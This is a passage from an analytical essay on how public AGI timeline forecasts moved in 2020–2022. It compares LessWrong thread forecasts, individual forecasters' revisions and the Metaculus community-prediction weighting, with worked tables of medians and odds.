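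The medians of 2054, 2046 and 2040 are all based on a 25% chance that current methods suffice. Changing that figure has an even larger effect. The table below varies it and scales the rest of Perez's description in proportion.

| Current methods suffice | Spread evenly to 2100 | After 2100 or never | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 72% | 18% | About 2065 |
| 25% (Perez) | 60% | 15% | About 2054 |
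| 30% | 56% | 14% | About 2049 |
| 35% | 52% | 13% | About 2044 |
| 40% | 48% | 12% | 2037 or 2038 |

Raising the chance that current methods suffice from 25% to 40% brings the median forward by about 16 years. Perez would have reached 40% by changing his estimate for a single stage, the chance that the model learns to act, from 50% to 80%. Going from 25% to 40% doubles the odds, from 1:3 to 2:3. A single piece of evidence would justify that if it were twice as likely in a world where current methods suffice as in one where they don't, and a reasonable person could have seen GPT-3 as such evidence.

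Other parts of the forecast would hardly have moved. If probability is spread evenly within each half of the prosaic period, the date by which AGI has a 25% chance moves from about 2032 to 2029, and the 75% date from about 2087 to 2079. The median moves furthest because it is on the flat part of the curve.

The Metaculus weak-AGI median fell by about 18 years in 2020, nearly the same amount. Its forecasters may have had a differently shaped distribution, so they did not necessarily change their minds to a similar degree.

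Kokotajlo's forecast also depended heavily on how he spread the remaining probability. He described his reasoning as basically similar to Perez's and gave similar main numbers, a 30% chance that current methods suffice and 15% of the probability after 2100. If he had spread the remainder evenly, as Perez did, his median would have been about 2050. It was late 2034 because he put much of the remainder in the years around 2030. He thought that ten years was enough time for several projects on the scale of the Manhattan Project, and that if AGI had not arrived by 2040, progress might well have stalled.

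### Why the forecasters disagreed

Kokotajlo expected that if 100,000 times more computing power was enough for transformative AI, it would probably arrive within about five years. Pace objected that even if scaling worked, the necessary projects might be very large, and people are not good at coordinating large projects. He asked how long the Large Hadron Collider had taken to build. Kokotajlo replied that this would matter only in a narrow range of cases, where AGI needed between 100,000 and ten million times more computing power. Below that range, developers could manage with existing resources, and above it they would have to wait for new ideas anyway.

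Samuel Dylan Martin doubted that a better language model would be enough for AGI. He used AI researcher Stuart Russell's list of abilities that machines still lacked: human-like language comprehension, learning that builds on earlier learning, discovering new kinds of action, and managing one's own mental activity. Martin thought a successor to GPT-3 might master language by about 2025, but he saw almost no progress on long-term planning. He estimated that progress so far had taken roughly six decades, so the remaining steps would take until about 2050 even at twice the speed. He therefore gave AGI before 2030 a 5% chance, while Kokotajlo gave it 39%, and another user suggested terms for a bet between them.

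Datscilly made the forecast after reading a news article about GPT-3 but mostly ignored what the model could do. The forecast relied mainly on a rule of thumb that something has a 50% chance of lasting at least as long again as it already has. Datscilly counted from the Dartmouth summer conference of 1956, 64 years earlier, which is usually regarded as the start of AI research. If the search for AGI has lasted *T* years, the rule gives a chance of *t* / (*T* + *t*) that it ends within the next *t* years. With *T* = 64, the chance reaches 25% after 21 years (about 2041), 50% after 64 (about 2084) and 75% after 192 (about 2212). Datscilly then combined this with a more optimistic estimate for the case in which existing methods are enough.

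The rule is a useful check on enthusiasm because it would have given practically the same answer if OpenAI had never released GPT-3, but that is also a weakness, and commenters found others. The rule always makes the next few years more likely than any later period of the same length. It gives AGI a 7% chance within five years, which one user thought too high given what was known about the state of the field. Another user passed on a suggestion to count researchers' work instead of years. Most AI researchers had been active only in the previous decade, so if the field was halfway through the work needed, the second half would take far less than 64 years. The same user doubted that either version made sense, because a research field has no natural finishing point.

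Tim Dettmers, who had worked on running large neural networks across many processors, gave the most pessimistic argument about hardware. He believed AGI was physically impossible on ordinary computers. Engineers cannot make components smaller than atoms, chips can shed only so much heat per unit of area, and connecting more processors brings diminishing returns, so that doubling their number sometimes makes training slower. He expected these limits to block further gains within a few years, after capability had grown perhaps another hundredfold. He thought AGI would arrive only if quantum computing became powerful enough around 2035 to 2037.

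A user called Veedrac disagreed strongly and answered the point about distance with a thought experiment. A signal takes about five milliseconds to pass from one neuron to the next, and in that time light travels about 1,500 kilometres, roughly the radius of the moon. A computer the size of the moon could therefore exchange signals as quickly as a brain does. Veedrac thought the real obstacle was the speed of memory and of the links between chips, and that new technology could improve both. The two could not settle the matter because they disagreed about what engineers would manage to build.

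Adele Lopez, who thought many people had "updated too much on GPT-3", did not dispute the claims about hardware, and believed that enough people were working on AI to find the missing insights before too long. That view is compatible with a fairly early median, but not with the early hump, the part of the curve that GPT-3 had raised most.

### What the thread can show

The August thread cannot show that GPT-3 changed anyone's timeline, because it began three months after the GPT-3 paper and nobody had collected the same people's forecasts in the spring. It does contain people's own accounts. When a user asked whether GPT-3 had really influenced the forecasts as much as it seemed to, one participant replied that it had influenced theirs significantly, but mostly by giving them a reason to think harder about timelines, and less through the evidence it provided. If that was common, some of the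 movement in 2020 came from people working out a considered forecast for the first time.

The sample was small and self-selected. Anyone with an account could post, and people with strong opinions about AGI were probably more likely to do so. Votes determined each forecast's weight. LessWrong readers vote for comments they find interesting or well argued, and early comments have more time to collect votes, so the weights measure popularity, not accuracy. With only 14 forecasts, one popular comment could shift the result considerably. Suppose a forecaster with a tenth of the votes had put all their probability before mid-2047. Without that forecast, the chance of AGI by mid-2047 would drop from 50% to 44%, and the median would be several years later.

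The forecasts were also not fully independent. Perez took his estimate of how far models could grow from conversations with Dettmers. Another contributor posted a quick estimate and named Dettmers's reasoning as the most convincing in the thread. NunoSempere started from datscilly's curve, partly because he had worked with and trusted datscilly, then moved some probability from the next five years to later dates. The thread was meant for sharing arguments, but this meant that one mistaken argument could affect several curves.

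Definitions mattered at least as much. Dettmers thought AGI would probably never arrive, but he required a system that makes no "silly" mistakes a competent human would avoid. He wrote that if AGI only had to solve problems better than humans on average, his forecast would be much like Perez's. That definition would have moved his median to around the middle of the century. A reader of *Reflections* pointed out that Metaculus users' median forecast for transformative economic growth, a much more demanding event, was 2093. Another reader added that it had since jumped to 2189 within about a week.

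The organisers had left the definition of AGI open, and people disagreed about whether that was wise. One user preferred the exact criteria on Metaculus and argued that it would be better to predict the growth of the world economy. jungofthewon, Ought's chief operating officer, replied that a loose question lets people share the beliefs they already have, and that the conversation was at least as valuable as precise forecasts. Ngo also thought the loose question had worked surprisingly well, because it brought out disagreements about what AGI means. That is a fair defence of the question as a way to start a conversation, but a median of 14 answers to several different questions is hard to interpret.

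The thread's forecast is especially hard to compare with Metaculus. Its median was 15 years later than the Metaculus weak-AGI median in the same month, although LessWrong users were, if anything, more inclined than most people to expect AGI soon. The most likely reason is that the weak-AGI question required only four modest tests, while most people in the thread had something closer to full human ability in mind. A fifth of the thread's probability was also on dates after 2100 or on "never", which pushed the median later. The 15-year gap therefore does not show that one group was more optimistic about AI than the other.

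Few people changed their forecasts in public. Ngo counted two updates in the comments, by Pace and Perez, and several more outside the thread. Pace had first given a 30% chance that humanity would reach a stable state in which nobody could build AGI alone, and would then take as long as it needed to make AGI safe. Lopez called this "wildly optimistic". Pace cut the combined chance of that scenario and a collapse of civilisation to 15%, and raised his estimate for the current approach from 10% to 20%. Perez, after feedback from the AI researcher Adam Gleave, raised his probability for dates after 2100 from 5% to 15%. By hand calculation, this moved his median about five years later, from 2049 to 2054. Pace moved towards earlier dates and Perez towards later ones, so their updates do not suggest that the discussion pushed people in one direction.

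Dettmers also changed his curve, but only to make it match his opinion. He expected AGI in 2035 to 2037 or never, so he had drawn no probability after that peak. This implied that AGI was certain to arrive by 2037, nearly the opposite of what he believed. Perez noticed the mistake because Dettmers had written his reasons next to the graph, and asked whether he had meant to put some probability after 2100, which also covered "never". Dettmers then corrected the graph. On Metaculus, the same mistake by an anonymous user would have gone into the median uncorrected.

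### The November thread

In a November 2020 thread titled "AGI Predictions", LessWrong readers gave probabilities for a series of yes-or-no questions. Some were about safety, such as whether AGI would cause an existential catastrophe. Others were about how AGI would be built, including whether it would come from deep learning (training large neural networks, as in GPT-3) with only small variations.

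That last question bears indirectly on dates, since it is close to the one Perez answered with 25%. In his mixture, an answer of 40% would make the median 16 years earlier. But two readers could both answer 40% and have medians decades apart, depending on how soon they expected deep learning to succeed and how they spread the other 60%. Comparing the November answers with the August median of 2047 therefore cannot show whether LessWrong's timelines had moved in between.

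## How much did individual forecasters change their own dates?

A median forecast can change just because different people are forecasting, which is called the composition effect. Following the same people over time removes this effect, so it shows whether anyone changed their mind.

Eight people who wrote about timelines gave forecasts at two or more points between 2015 and 2022. Six ended with earlier dates than they started with. But only Kokotajlo has a dated forecast from 2021 that is earlier than his previous one, so these records do not show a general move towards earlier dates in 2021, when the Metaculus medians drifted later.

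The dates below are medians unless the table gives a percentage.

| Person | Event forecast | Earlier date (when stated) | Later date (when stated) | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Irpan | AI that matches people at 95% or more of economically valuable work | 10% by 2045, 50% by 2050, 90% by 2070 (2015) | 10% by 2035, 50% by 2045, 90% by 2070 (18 August 2020) | Better research tools, learning from unlabelled data, a larger role for computing power |
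| Daniel Kokotajlo | Human-level or transformative AI | Late 2034 (August 2020) | 2030 (about August 2021) | None for the earlier median |
| Matthew Barnett | Radical economic, technological or scientific progress; later, AGI by a definition about as demanding | 2079 (August 2020) | About 2060 (no date in the text) | Investment in AI could become enormous |
| Rohin Shah | Transformative AI | About 2040 (2019), then later than 2045 (August 2020) | About 2045 (no date in the text) | AI would speed up AI research, and simpler models might be enough |
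| Mati Roy | AI better than any living person at any task | After 2100 or never (August 2020) | About 2050 (probably after March 2022) | A long conversation about scaling |
| Ajeya Cotra | Transformative AI | About 2050 (2020) | About 2040 (2022) | Automating AI research would be enough |
| Holden Karnofsky | Transformative AI | At least 10% by 2036 (2016) | More than 10% by 2036, 50% by 2060 (17 August 2021) | None, as the 10% did not change |
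| Eli Lifland | Transformative AI | About 2060 (2021) | About 2050 (July 2022) | Faster progress than he had forecast on two tests of AI models |

### Irpan and GPT-3

Irpan attributed little of his change to GPT-3. In *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up*, Irpan (2020) wrote that he had revised his dates "before people started toying with GPT-3", and that GPT-3 prompted him to explain the revision in public. The GPT-3 paper came out before most people could try the model, so it may still have influenced him. But he wrote that GPT-3 was not, by itself, a reason to radically change what he thought possible.

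He gave several broader reasons. Over the previous five years, research had surprised him more often than he expected, and not always by going faster, so he widened the gap between his 10% and 90% dates from 25 years to 35. He had also been judging the future by the tools of 2015. An essay by Yudkowsky persuaded him that people often judge a problem's difficulty by current tools and forget that the tools will improve. Small improvements multiply, so ten separate gains of 1.26 times each produce about a tenfold gain.

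Irpan's third reason was that, by 2020, methods that learn from unlabelled data had improved faster than he had expected, first for images and then with GPT-3, which OpenAI trained largely on text from the web. In 2015 he had expected progress to slow because people would have to label ever larger datasets by hand. He estimated that a model ten times larger needs between 4 and 50 times as much data, and human labelling can't easily grow that fast.

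He had also changed his mind about where progress comes from. In 2015 he attributed half of it to computing power and half to better algorithms, but now he thought the split was more like 65 to 35. Demand for faster hardware comes from consumers worldwide, while new ideas depend on the size of the research community, so a bigger role for hardware meant earlier dates.

GPT-3 was an example in several of these arguments. He held back because models had been slower than he expected at applying what they learned on one task to another, and because learning from unlabelled data might work well only for language.

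None of these reasons leads to a particular year. Irpan said that his dates came from a gut feeling and that he had no argument for moving them by ten years instead of five or 15. In the LessWrong discussion of his post, one reader thought his reasons justified a bigger change. To that reader, a 10% chance of AGI by 2035 seemed far too low if 65% of progress came from computing power and, by then, a dollar bought at least 20 times more of it and training budgets had grown a thousandfold.

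Irpan's median moved only five years, from 2050 to 2045, but his probability of AGI by 2045 rose from 10% in his 2015 forecast to 50% in 2020, a ninefold increase in the odds. The increase was so large because his 2015 forecast put 40% of the probability between 2045 and 2050, a shape he later called "absurdly skewed". His probability of AGI by 2050 changed much less, from 50% to about 58% if the 40% between his new 50% and 90% dates is spread evenly. Part of Irpan's revision therefore corrected a badly shaped forecast, and would have made sense even if AI had progressed exactly as he expected.

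### Kokotajlo's median and his peak

Kokotajlo had a median of late 2034 in the August 2020 thread. He wrote that he had thought about the question a fair amount and mostly expected small updates. A year later he commented that his median was now 2030.

All the reasons in that comment are reasons to expect AGI later. He had become more aware that scaling up a model takes a lot of software engineering as well as money, and that using at least 10,000 times more computing power would mean building new chip factories. Also, 2020 had passed without AGI. He therefore lowered his probability of AGI arriving between 2020 and 2025, and thought the peak of his curve might be slightly later. He did not explain why his median had moved earlier.

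The two changes are compatible. In August 2020 Kokotajlo gave about a 39% chance of AGI before 2030, and his new median of 2030 means roughly 50%, so about ten percentage points must have moved from later years into the 2020s. Since the years up to 2025 lost probability, the second half of the decade gained more than ten points. He had become more confident about when AGI would arrive, and his median moved earlier because so much of his remaining uncertainty had been about later years.

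The thread organisers' summary gave 25 June 2030 as the earliest median of any single forecast, but this was most likely not Kokotajlo's 2030. The organisers last updated the combined forecast on 1 September 2020, when his median was still late 2034. The earliest median may have come from a contributor who thought that two changes to the design of existing models might be enough for AGI and that both seemed within reach that decade. Another participant called Kokotajlo the most bullish forecaster in the thread, but because his curve peaked around 2025. A forecaster with a later peak and less probability on distant dates could easily have had an earlier median.

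The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group to which Kokotajlo and Lifland belong, gives a longer history in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). It puts Kokotajlo's median at 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020, 2030 in November 2020 and 2029 in August 2021. His median appears to have dropped 20 years during 2020, but most of these figures should be read with caution.

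Kokotajlo's first two medians are reconstructions. He answered a Metaculus question about whether machines would reach parity with humans by 2040, giving 30% in 2018 and 40% in early 2020. AI Futures Project converted these answers to medians, marking each "maybe". In August 2020 his median was before 2035, so his probability for 2040 was above 50%. If he had the same event in mind each time, his probability rose from 30% to 40% to over 50%. The first ten-point increase came before GPT-3 and the rest after it, or at least after early 2020. This steady rise is far less dramatic than a fall in his median from 2070 to 2030.

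The November 2020 figure is for the "point of no return", not AGI. Kokotajlo (2020) used this phrase in a 21 October post, *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, for the day when people trying to reduce the risks of AI lose the ability to do much about them. He thought this might happen years before anyone deployed AGI. A 50% chance of passing that point by 2030 fits well with an AGI median of 2034, so the November figure is not evidence that his AGI median had already moved.

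The 2029 figure comes from a remark he made more than a year later, while his comment from the time gives 2030. The one-year difference hardly matters here, but it suggests that such recollections are imprecise. The same history also has two dates for when he joined OpenAI, early 2022 in one entry and late 2022 in another.

### Edits in the August thread

Three other contributors returned to the August 2020 thread and revised their forecasts. Barnett, who wrote often about AI timelines, originally gave a 25% chance by 2049 and 50% by 2079, with 39% on dates after 2100. He accepted that AI demonstrations were impressive but thought that turning expensive demonstrations into real economic performance would take a great deal of work. He also expected that the hardest tasks to automate would hold everything else back.

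In his update he moved the median to about 2060 and reduced the probability of a date after 2100 to about 25%, mainly because he now found it plausible that the world would at some point spend more than 1% of its economic output on developing AI. He kept most of his reasons for later dates: regulation, the difficulty of making AI reliable, the high bar of automating physical labour and management, and a history of AI milestones that mattered less than people expected.

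Barnett's original forecast was so flat that a moderate change in probability moved his median by 19 years. If his 25% between 2049 and 2079 was spread evenly, he had given a 34% chance of AGI by 2060. Raising that to 50% slightly less than doubles the odds. Some of the change may also come from the definition. He originally forecast the first year of radical progress, and later adopted a definition of AGI that he thought was about as difficult as transformative AI, "though perhaps still slightly easier".

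Shah, an AI safety researcher who wrote a newsletter about the field, said his median had apparently been around 2040 in 2019, before he read Cotra's report on timelines. In the August 2020 thread, he adjusted the output of a quantitative model and arrived at a median somewhere after 2045, then updated it to about 2045. His date was still later than in 2019, while the Metaculus median had fallen over the same period.

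He gave several reasons for moving his date earlier again. AI that isn't yet transformative might speed up AI research. Training a model takes far more computing power than using it, so companies might get good results by running many simple models many times, without needing one as capable as a human brain. He was also more confident that developers could reach transformative AI by training models on short tasks, which takes less computing power. In the other direction, he thought he had given too little weight to regulation and to the difficulty of making AI robust.

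Shah also changed the event he was forecasting, from the end of a model's training to its visible economic impact. The impact comes later, so his revised median would have been earlier than 2045 under his original definition. His views on AI therefore changed by more than the difference between the two dates.

Roy's forecast changed most. In August 2020 this LessWrong user gave AGI a 1% chance of having already arrived, a 21% chance of arriving before 2100, a 26% chance of arriving after that, and a 52% chance of never arriving, mostly because humanity might go extinct. The definition required the AI to be better at any task than any human living in 2020.

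Roy later noticed that asking the question differently gave a very different answer. AI that could beat people at any *game* seemed much closer than AI that could beat them at any task, yet a game is just a task for which somebody has specified exactly what counts as success. Roy concluded that capable AI was not so far away, but that being able to tell it precisely what people want, such as how to clean a home without causing any harm, was further off. Roy had written this comment by 10 October 2021, when a correction to it appeared, and still quoted the old figure of 21%.

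On 19 March 2022, Roy reported talking with someone for many hours about the scaling hypothesis and now being able to "see a path to AGI by 2040". Roy had not yet put numbers on the change. A revised forecast, which presumably came later, gives AGI an 18% chance of arriving before 2033, another 18% by 2043 and another 18% by 2053, with a median of about 2050.

### Cotra's report and its readers

Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, wrote a long report on timelines that became known as the biological anchors report. She worked on it mainly between May 2019 and July 2020 and posted it on LessWrong in September. She used estimates of how much computation the human brain performs to set the size of a hypothetical AI model, then estimated how much computing power it would take to train that model and when someone could afford it. Her median for transformative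 AI was about 2050. She finished most of the work a month or so after the release of GPT-3, so her forecast came after that model.

Ajeya Cotra published a revised forecast in 2022, with a median of about 2040. Her probability of transformative AI by 2036 rose from 15% to 35%, and by 2050 from 50% to 60%.

The biggest reason for Cotra's change was that she lowered her bar for a transformative model. She had imagined that it would need to do almost everything a remote worker can do, especially scientific research. She now thought it would be enough to automate most of AI research, since AI would then improve quickly and could take over science soon afterwards. For example, if the field needed ten more years of work to build an AI scientist, AI systems that sped up that work tenfold would cut the time to one year.

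In 2020 she had also thought that such a model would probably need to learn new skills efficiently, and that this would require very expensive training on many long tasks, each of which might take a human hours or more. By 2022 she thought that a model trained on short programming tasks could speed up AI research without learning new skills efficiently. Models had also done better than forecasters expected on several tests. On the other hand, she was surprised by how few companies had found valuable uses for language models, which made her think that the models were less impressive than they had seemed or harder to turn into products.

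Cotra described the changes as fairly gradual and said she was not reacting to any one event. Some of the change must have happened in 2021, but she published no figure that year showing how much. The two medians may also refer to slightly different events. As a LessWrong commenter later pointed out, the 2020 model estimated when training a transformative system would become affordable, which is some time before anyone has built and used one.

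Her report considerably influenced other forecasters, though not always in the same direction. Shah moved his median later after reading it. Karnofsky, a leader of Open Philanthropy, said it had moved his dates later too, because it showed him that some arguments for early dates were weaker than he had believed. He suspected that it had made other people's dates earlier.

Karnofsky's own forecasts don't show how much he changed his dates. In 2016 he put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years, or by 2036, at 10% or more. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI timelines* dates his next forecast to 17 August 2021 and quotes it as "more than a 10% chance" by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. Keeping the 10% minimum for 2036 was a slight move towards earlier dates, because five of the 20 years had passed. If the chance had been exactly 10% in 2016 and the same in every year,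 only about 7.6% would have been left for the remaining 15. But both numbers are minimums, so his actual estimate could have risen and fallen a good deal between the two forecasts.

Lifland, a forecaster who later worked with Kokotajlo on AI scenarios, drew on Karnofsky's work as well as Cotra's report, whose dates he moved later to allow for obstacles it might have missed. By 2021 his timeline was roughly the same as Karnofsky's, with a median of about 2060. According to AI Futures Project, he generally assumed at the time that people who work on AI and AI safety are biased towards short timelines, or that people with short timelines are more likely to take up the work.

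In July 2022 Lifland moved his median to about 2050 and put a 20% probability on 2036 or earlier. He gave two reasons: Kokotajlo's work, and the fact that he and other forecasters had badly underestimated how fast models would improve on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, an exam covering many academic subjects. On the weak-AGI question, Lifland had forecast a median of 2041 some time in 2020. He is the only one of the eight with a known individual forecast on that question, and there is no later one to compare it with.

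Cotra's report might help explain why the Metaculus medians drifted later from the end of 2020. It appeared in September 2020 with a median of 2050, when the weak-AGI median was 2032, and was the most detailed analysis of the subject that forecasters had seen. At least two people who read it moved to later dates. However, its median is for a much more demanding event than the one in the weak-AGI question, and no Metaculus user is known to have cited the report as a reason for moving later.

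### How large were the changes, and when did they happen?

Medians exaggerate some of these changes and conceal others, so it helps to compare each person's chance of AGI by a fixed year.

| Person | By the year | Earlier chance | Later chance | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irpan | 2045 | 10% | 50% | 9 |
| Irpan | 2050 | 50% | About 58% | 1.4 |
| Kokotajlo | 2030 | 39% | About 50% | 1.6 |
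| Barnett | 2060 | About 34% | 50% | 1.9 |
| Cotra | 2036 | 15% | 35% | 3 |
| Lifland | 2036 | Just over 10% | About 20% | About 2 |
| Roy | 2100 | 21% | At least 72% | Nearly 10, or more |

Most of the changes multiplied the odds by between 1.5 and 3, though the medians moved by five to 19 years. Two multipliers were much larger, one because Irpan's 2015 forecast had an unusual shape and the other because Roy had reconsidered what the question meant before changing any numbers.

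The Metaculus odds of AGI by 2047 fell by a factor of 1.6 to 3 between February and October 2021. A typical person on this list revised their forecast by about as much, but in the opposite direction. Ordinary revisions by individual forecasters could therefore have produced the whole 2021 drift, if most of them moved the same way.

Nobody on the list is known to have moved to a later date during 2021. Karnofsky did so after reading Cotra's report, but he didn't say when, and Shah had done so by August 2020. The reliably dated changes mostly came either by August 2020 (Irpan) or in 2022 (Roy, Cotra and Lifland). Kokotajlo moved to an earlier date between August 2020 and August 2021. Barnett and Shah also moved earlier, in 2021 or a later year. If both did so in 2021, three people moved earlier while the Metaculus medians moved later.

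The Metaculus medians also fell in 2020 and again in the spring of 2022, as the individual forecasts did, but the two differ for 2021. Either Metaculus forecasters lost confidence in a way that these eight people did not, or the medians moved for some reason other than forecasters changing their minds.

The thread contains one other statement about a change during 2020. The contributor who thought AGI might be possible that decade, with a model built on Transformers (the type of neural network behind GPT-3), added that "5 months ago I would have laughed at this". If the comment dates from the thread's first weeks, the change happened between about March and August, a period that includes the publication of the GPT-3 paper. The contributor, a self-described non-expert, gave no earlier forecast and did not say what had caused the change, but the comment is still closer to a before-and-after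 account of GPT-3 than anything Irpan or Kokotajlo wrote.

### Who announces a change of mind?

People who change their minds are more likely to write about it than people who don't. Suppose 20 people forecast when AGI will arrive, and over a year four of them move their dates ten years earlier, one moves ten years later and 15 don't change theirs. If only the five who moved write posts, readers will see an average shift of six years earlier, but the average across all 20 is a year and a half earlier.

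Forecasters whose dates had changed had more reason to write about them, and this clearly affected the records here. Irpan wrote his post because he had changed his dates and GPT-3 had made the subject topical. *Updating my AI timelines*, a later post apparently by Barnett, was written for a similar reason. Its author had offered bets to people with short timelines and become known for expecting AGI to take a long time, but his views had since changed substantially and people had the wrong idea of them. Cotra is a partial exception, since she said that her update was not a response to a sharp change and that a couple of people had asked for her views.

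The August thread allows a rough check. Most people who posted a forecast there didn't post a new one a year or more later. The four who did all reported a change, but anyone whose date hadn't changed would have had little reason to return. Some of the others had probably changed their minds without saying so, and some had lost interest.

Surveys avoid much of this problem because they collect researchers' answers whether or not their opinions have changed. Timelines Wiki lists a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which 738 machine learning researchers gave a median date of about 2059 for "high-level machine intelligence", some eight years earlier than in 2016. Barnett's date moved by more than twice as much. But the respondents differed between the two years, which could account for part of the change, and it isn't clear from the survey whether the change happened in 2020 or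 2021.

A person's forecast can also change from day to day. Cotra wrote that her probabilities had "bounced around quite a lot" while she worked on her report, and that she would have given meaningfully different numbers on a different day or if someone had phrased the question differently. When a reader pointed out that her 2022 forecast put 10% on the years up to 2026, only 5% on the next four and then 20% on the six after that, she agreed that the first number seemed a little high. She was tempted to push the 10% date back by a year or two, but expected the feeling to change quickly. Revisions as small as Irpan's five years or Kokotajlo's four and a half are hard to distinguish from this variation unless the forecaster explains what changed, as Irpan did.

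The eight people's forecasts were also not independent. Shah, Karnofsky and Lifland all used Cotra's report. Lifland matched Karnofsky's forecast and was later persuaded in part by Kokotajlo. Cotra thanked Kokotajlo for discussions that led to her revision, and Roy changed position after hours of conversation with one person. All eight belonged to or wrote for a community in which, as Cotra remarked in 2022, very short timelines had become much more common over the previous two years. If a few arguments were circulating in that community, six people moving their dates earlier is weaker evidence about AI than six separate judgements would be, though it is still good evidence that individuals changed their minds.

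## How much of the movement came from new forecasters rather than changed minds?

The Metaculus medians moved later during 2021, but there is no record that any of the eight people with repeated public forecasts did the same that year. A change in who was forecasting on Metaculus could explain the difference. About 20 people had forecast on the weak-AGI question in early 2020 and 284 had by March 2022, so more than nine in ten of the later group were newcomers.

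### How a median moves when nobody changes their mind

New forecasters can move a group's median by years even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose nine people give these median dates for AGI: 2030, 2035, 2040, 2045, 2050, 2055, 2060, 2070 and 2090. The group's median is 2050. Four more people then join, perhaps after reading about an impressive new AI system, and give 2028, 2030, 2032 and 2035. The median of all 13 dates is 2040.

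| Group | Dates | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Original nine | 2030, 2035, 2040, 2045, 2050, 2055, 2060, 2070, 2090 | 2050 |
| The nine and four newcomers | 2028, 2030, 2030, 2032, 2035, 2035, 2040, 2045, 2050, 2055, 2060, 2070, 2090 | 2040 |
| The nine, each ten years earlier | 2020, 2025, 2030, 2035, 2040, 2045, 2050, 2060, 2080 | 2040 |

A chart of the published median would show the same ten-year drop whether four people had joined or all nine had changed their minds. Departures can also move the median. If the forecasters who predicted 2070 and 2090 had left and nobody had joined, the median of the remaining seven would have been 2045.

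An example in Metaculus's guide for forecasters shows how a community prediction can move without anyone revising their forecast, though the guide uses it to explain how users withdraw a forecast. Alex gives an event 80% on all five days that a question is open. Bailey gives it 60% and withdraws after the third day, and Cedar joins on the second day with 20%. The community prediction falls from 70% to 60% when Cedar joins, then to 50% after Bailey withdraws.

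Newcomers' forecasts are also evidence. In April 2022 a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum noted that in a real-money market, a new participant's forecast would be as informative as an existing participant's change of mind. Metaculus users stake no money, so a newcomer's forecast there is weaker evidence.

Newcomers also probably tend to join when something has made AGI look close, so those who arrive after a striking demonstration are likely to expect it sooner than those who arrive in a quiet month. The median predicted date could then move earlier after every burst of publicity, whether or not the news justified it.

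There is some reason to trust such newcomers less. A Metaculus employee recomputed the community prediction on the site's yes-or-no questions with each user removed in turn. The average forecast made the community prediction slightly more accurate, but the average user made it slightly less accurate. This suggests that much of the improvement came from people who forecast often, while those who forecast only a few times tended to make the prediction worse. Nobody can run this test on the AGI questions until they resolve.

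### How Metaculus weighted the forecasts

The effect is stronger on Metaculus than in the example above, because the site gives recent forecasts more weight. According to Metaculus, the calculation has three steps:

1. Keep only the latest forecast from each user.
2. Number these forecasts from oldest to newest, starting at 1.
3. Give forecast number *n* a weight proportional to e^√*n*, where e is about 2.718.

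The 16th forecast therefore counts 20 times as much as the first. On date questions, the weights apply to each user's whole probability distribution.

The guide also gives a rule of thumb that, on a question with *N* forecasters, about √*N* of them need to forecast or update to change the community prediction substantially. A LessWrong user quoted this rule in spring 2022, so Metaculus was using it by then. It probably applied in early 2020 too.

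With 20 forecasters, the square root is about 4.5, so four or five people could change the figure substantially. Adding up the weights gives a similar answer, since the newest five forecasts hold 54% of the total and the oldest ten hold 18%. Claims about how far the forecast has fallen since early 2020 start from a median of about 2050, which may have largely reflected the opinions of about five people.

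In spring 2022 there were 298 forecasters, and the square root of 298 is about 17. The newest 17 forecasts made up 6% of the total and had 41% of the weight.

In the example with nine forecasters, the four newcomers would hold 57% of the weight if they joined after everyone else. If they joined in the order listed, the weighted median of the 13 dates would be 2035, five years earlier than the simple median.

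| When | Forecasters on the weak-AGI question | Square root | Newest forecasts that hold half the weight | Who gave the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | About 20 | 4 to 5 | 5 | The Decoder, 2023 |
| March 2022 | 284 | 17 | 22 | Effective Altruism Forum commenter, April 2022 |
| April 2022 | 354 | 19 | 24 | The same commenter |
| Spring 2023 | 747 | 27 | 36 | The Decoder, 2023 |
| July 2025 | 1,663 | 41 | 55 | Metaculus |
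| June 2026 | About 1,700 | 41 | 55 | Metaculus |

The weight column is calculated from the formula and assumes that everyone counted still had a standing forecast. Between early 2020 and mid-2026, the number of forecasters grew about 85-fold, but the number whose latest forecasts supply half the weight grew only about 11-fold. The community prediction therefore reflects a much smaller group than the forecaster count suggests.

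The weighting is useful because a plain median of 1,700 forecasts, many of them years old, would hardly change after news. But it lets a few dozen people move the figure, whether they have just changed their minds or just joined.

### The drop of April 2022

The best-documented case is from spring 2022, when the weak-AGI median fell from about 2043 to 2036. Several strong research results had appeared within a few weeks, and people on LessWrong were discussing them with some alarm.

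The median fell in at least two stages. When the question had 298 forecasters, a LessWrong user reported that the median had gone from 2043 to 2039 within a week, after almost 18 new predictions. The user was replying to a claim that the published figure might take months to catch up with events. By 12 April the median was 2036.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum noted that the number of forecasters had risen by 25% in a month, from 284 to 354, and that about 60 of the newcomers had arrived in the last few days. The commenter suspected that the papers, the reaction on LessWrong and attention from a popular blog had drawn many people to the question. Because the question was long-term, had no money at stake and touched on what it meant to belong to the community, the commenter did not know whether they had updated thoughtfully or panicked and followed the crowd. The commenter asked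 whether anyone could separate existing forecasters who had changed their predictions from new ones who had joined, but nobody in the discussion could.

The forecaster count shows how many people joined, but not how many of the existing 284 revised their forecasts. The newcomers' weight depends heavily on how many did.

| Earlier forecasters who also updated during the month | Share of the weight held by the 70 newcomers |
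|---|---|
| None | 88% |
| 35 | 64% |
| 70 | 49% |
| 140 | 33% |

These shares come from the weighting formula and assume that new and returning forecasters were spread evenly through the month. In the first row, the published median is practically the newcomers' own median, and it would look about the same even if all 284 earlier forecasters had kept their old dates. In the last row, newcomers still affect the median, but a seven-year drop would almost certainly have required some earlier forecasters to change their minds too.

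The timing of the drop is mild evidence that returning forecasters contributed to it. When the LessWrong user wrote, the question had gained at most 14 forecasters since the count of 284, and the week had brought almost 18 predictions. At least a few of those predictions therefore probably came from people who had forecast before, though the figures are too rough to be sure. The median fell by four years in that stage and by another three as the next 56 people joined, so more than half of the drop came before most of the newcomers did. The evidence is only mild because 14 newcomers out of 298 forecasters could have held up to 35% of the weight in the median.

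### What this implies for 2020 and 2021

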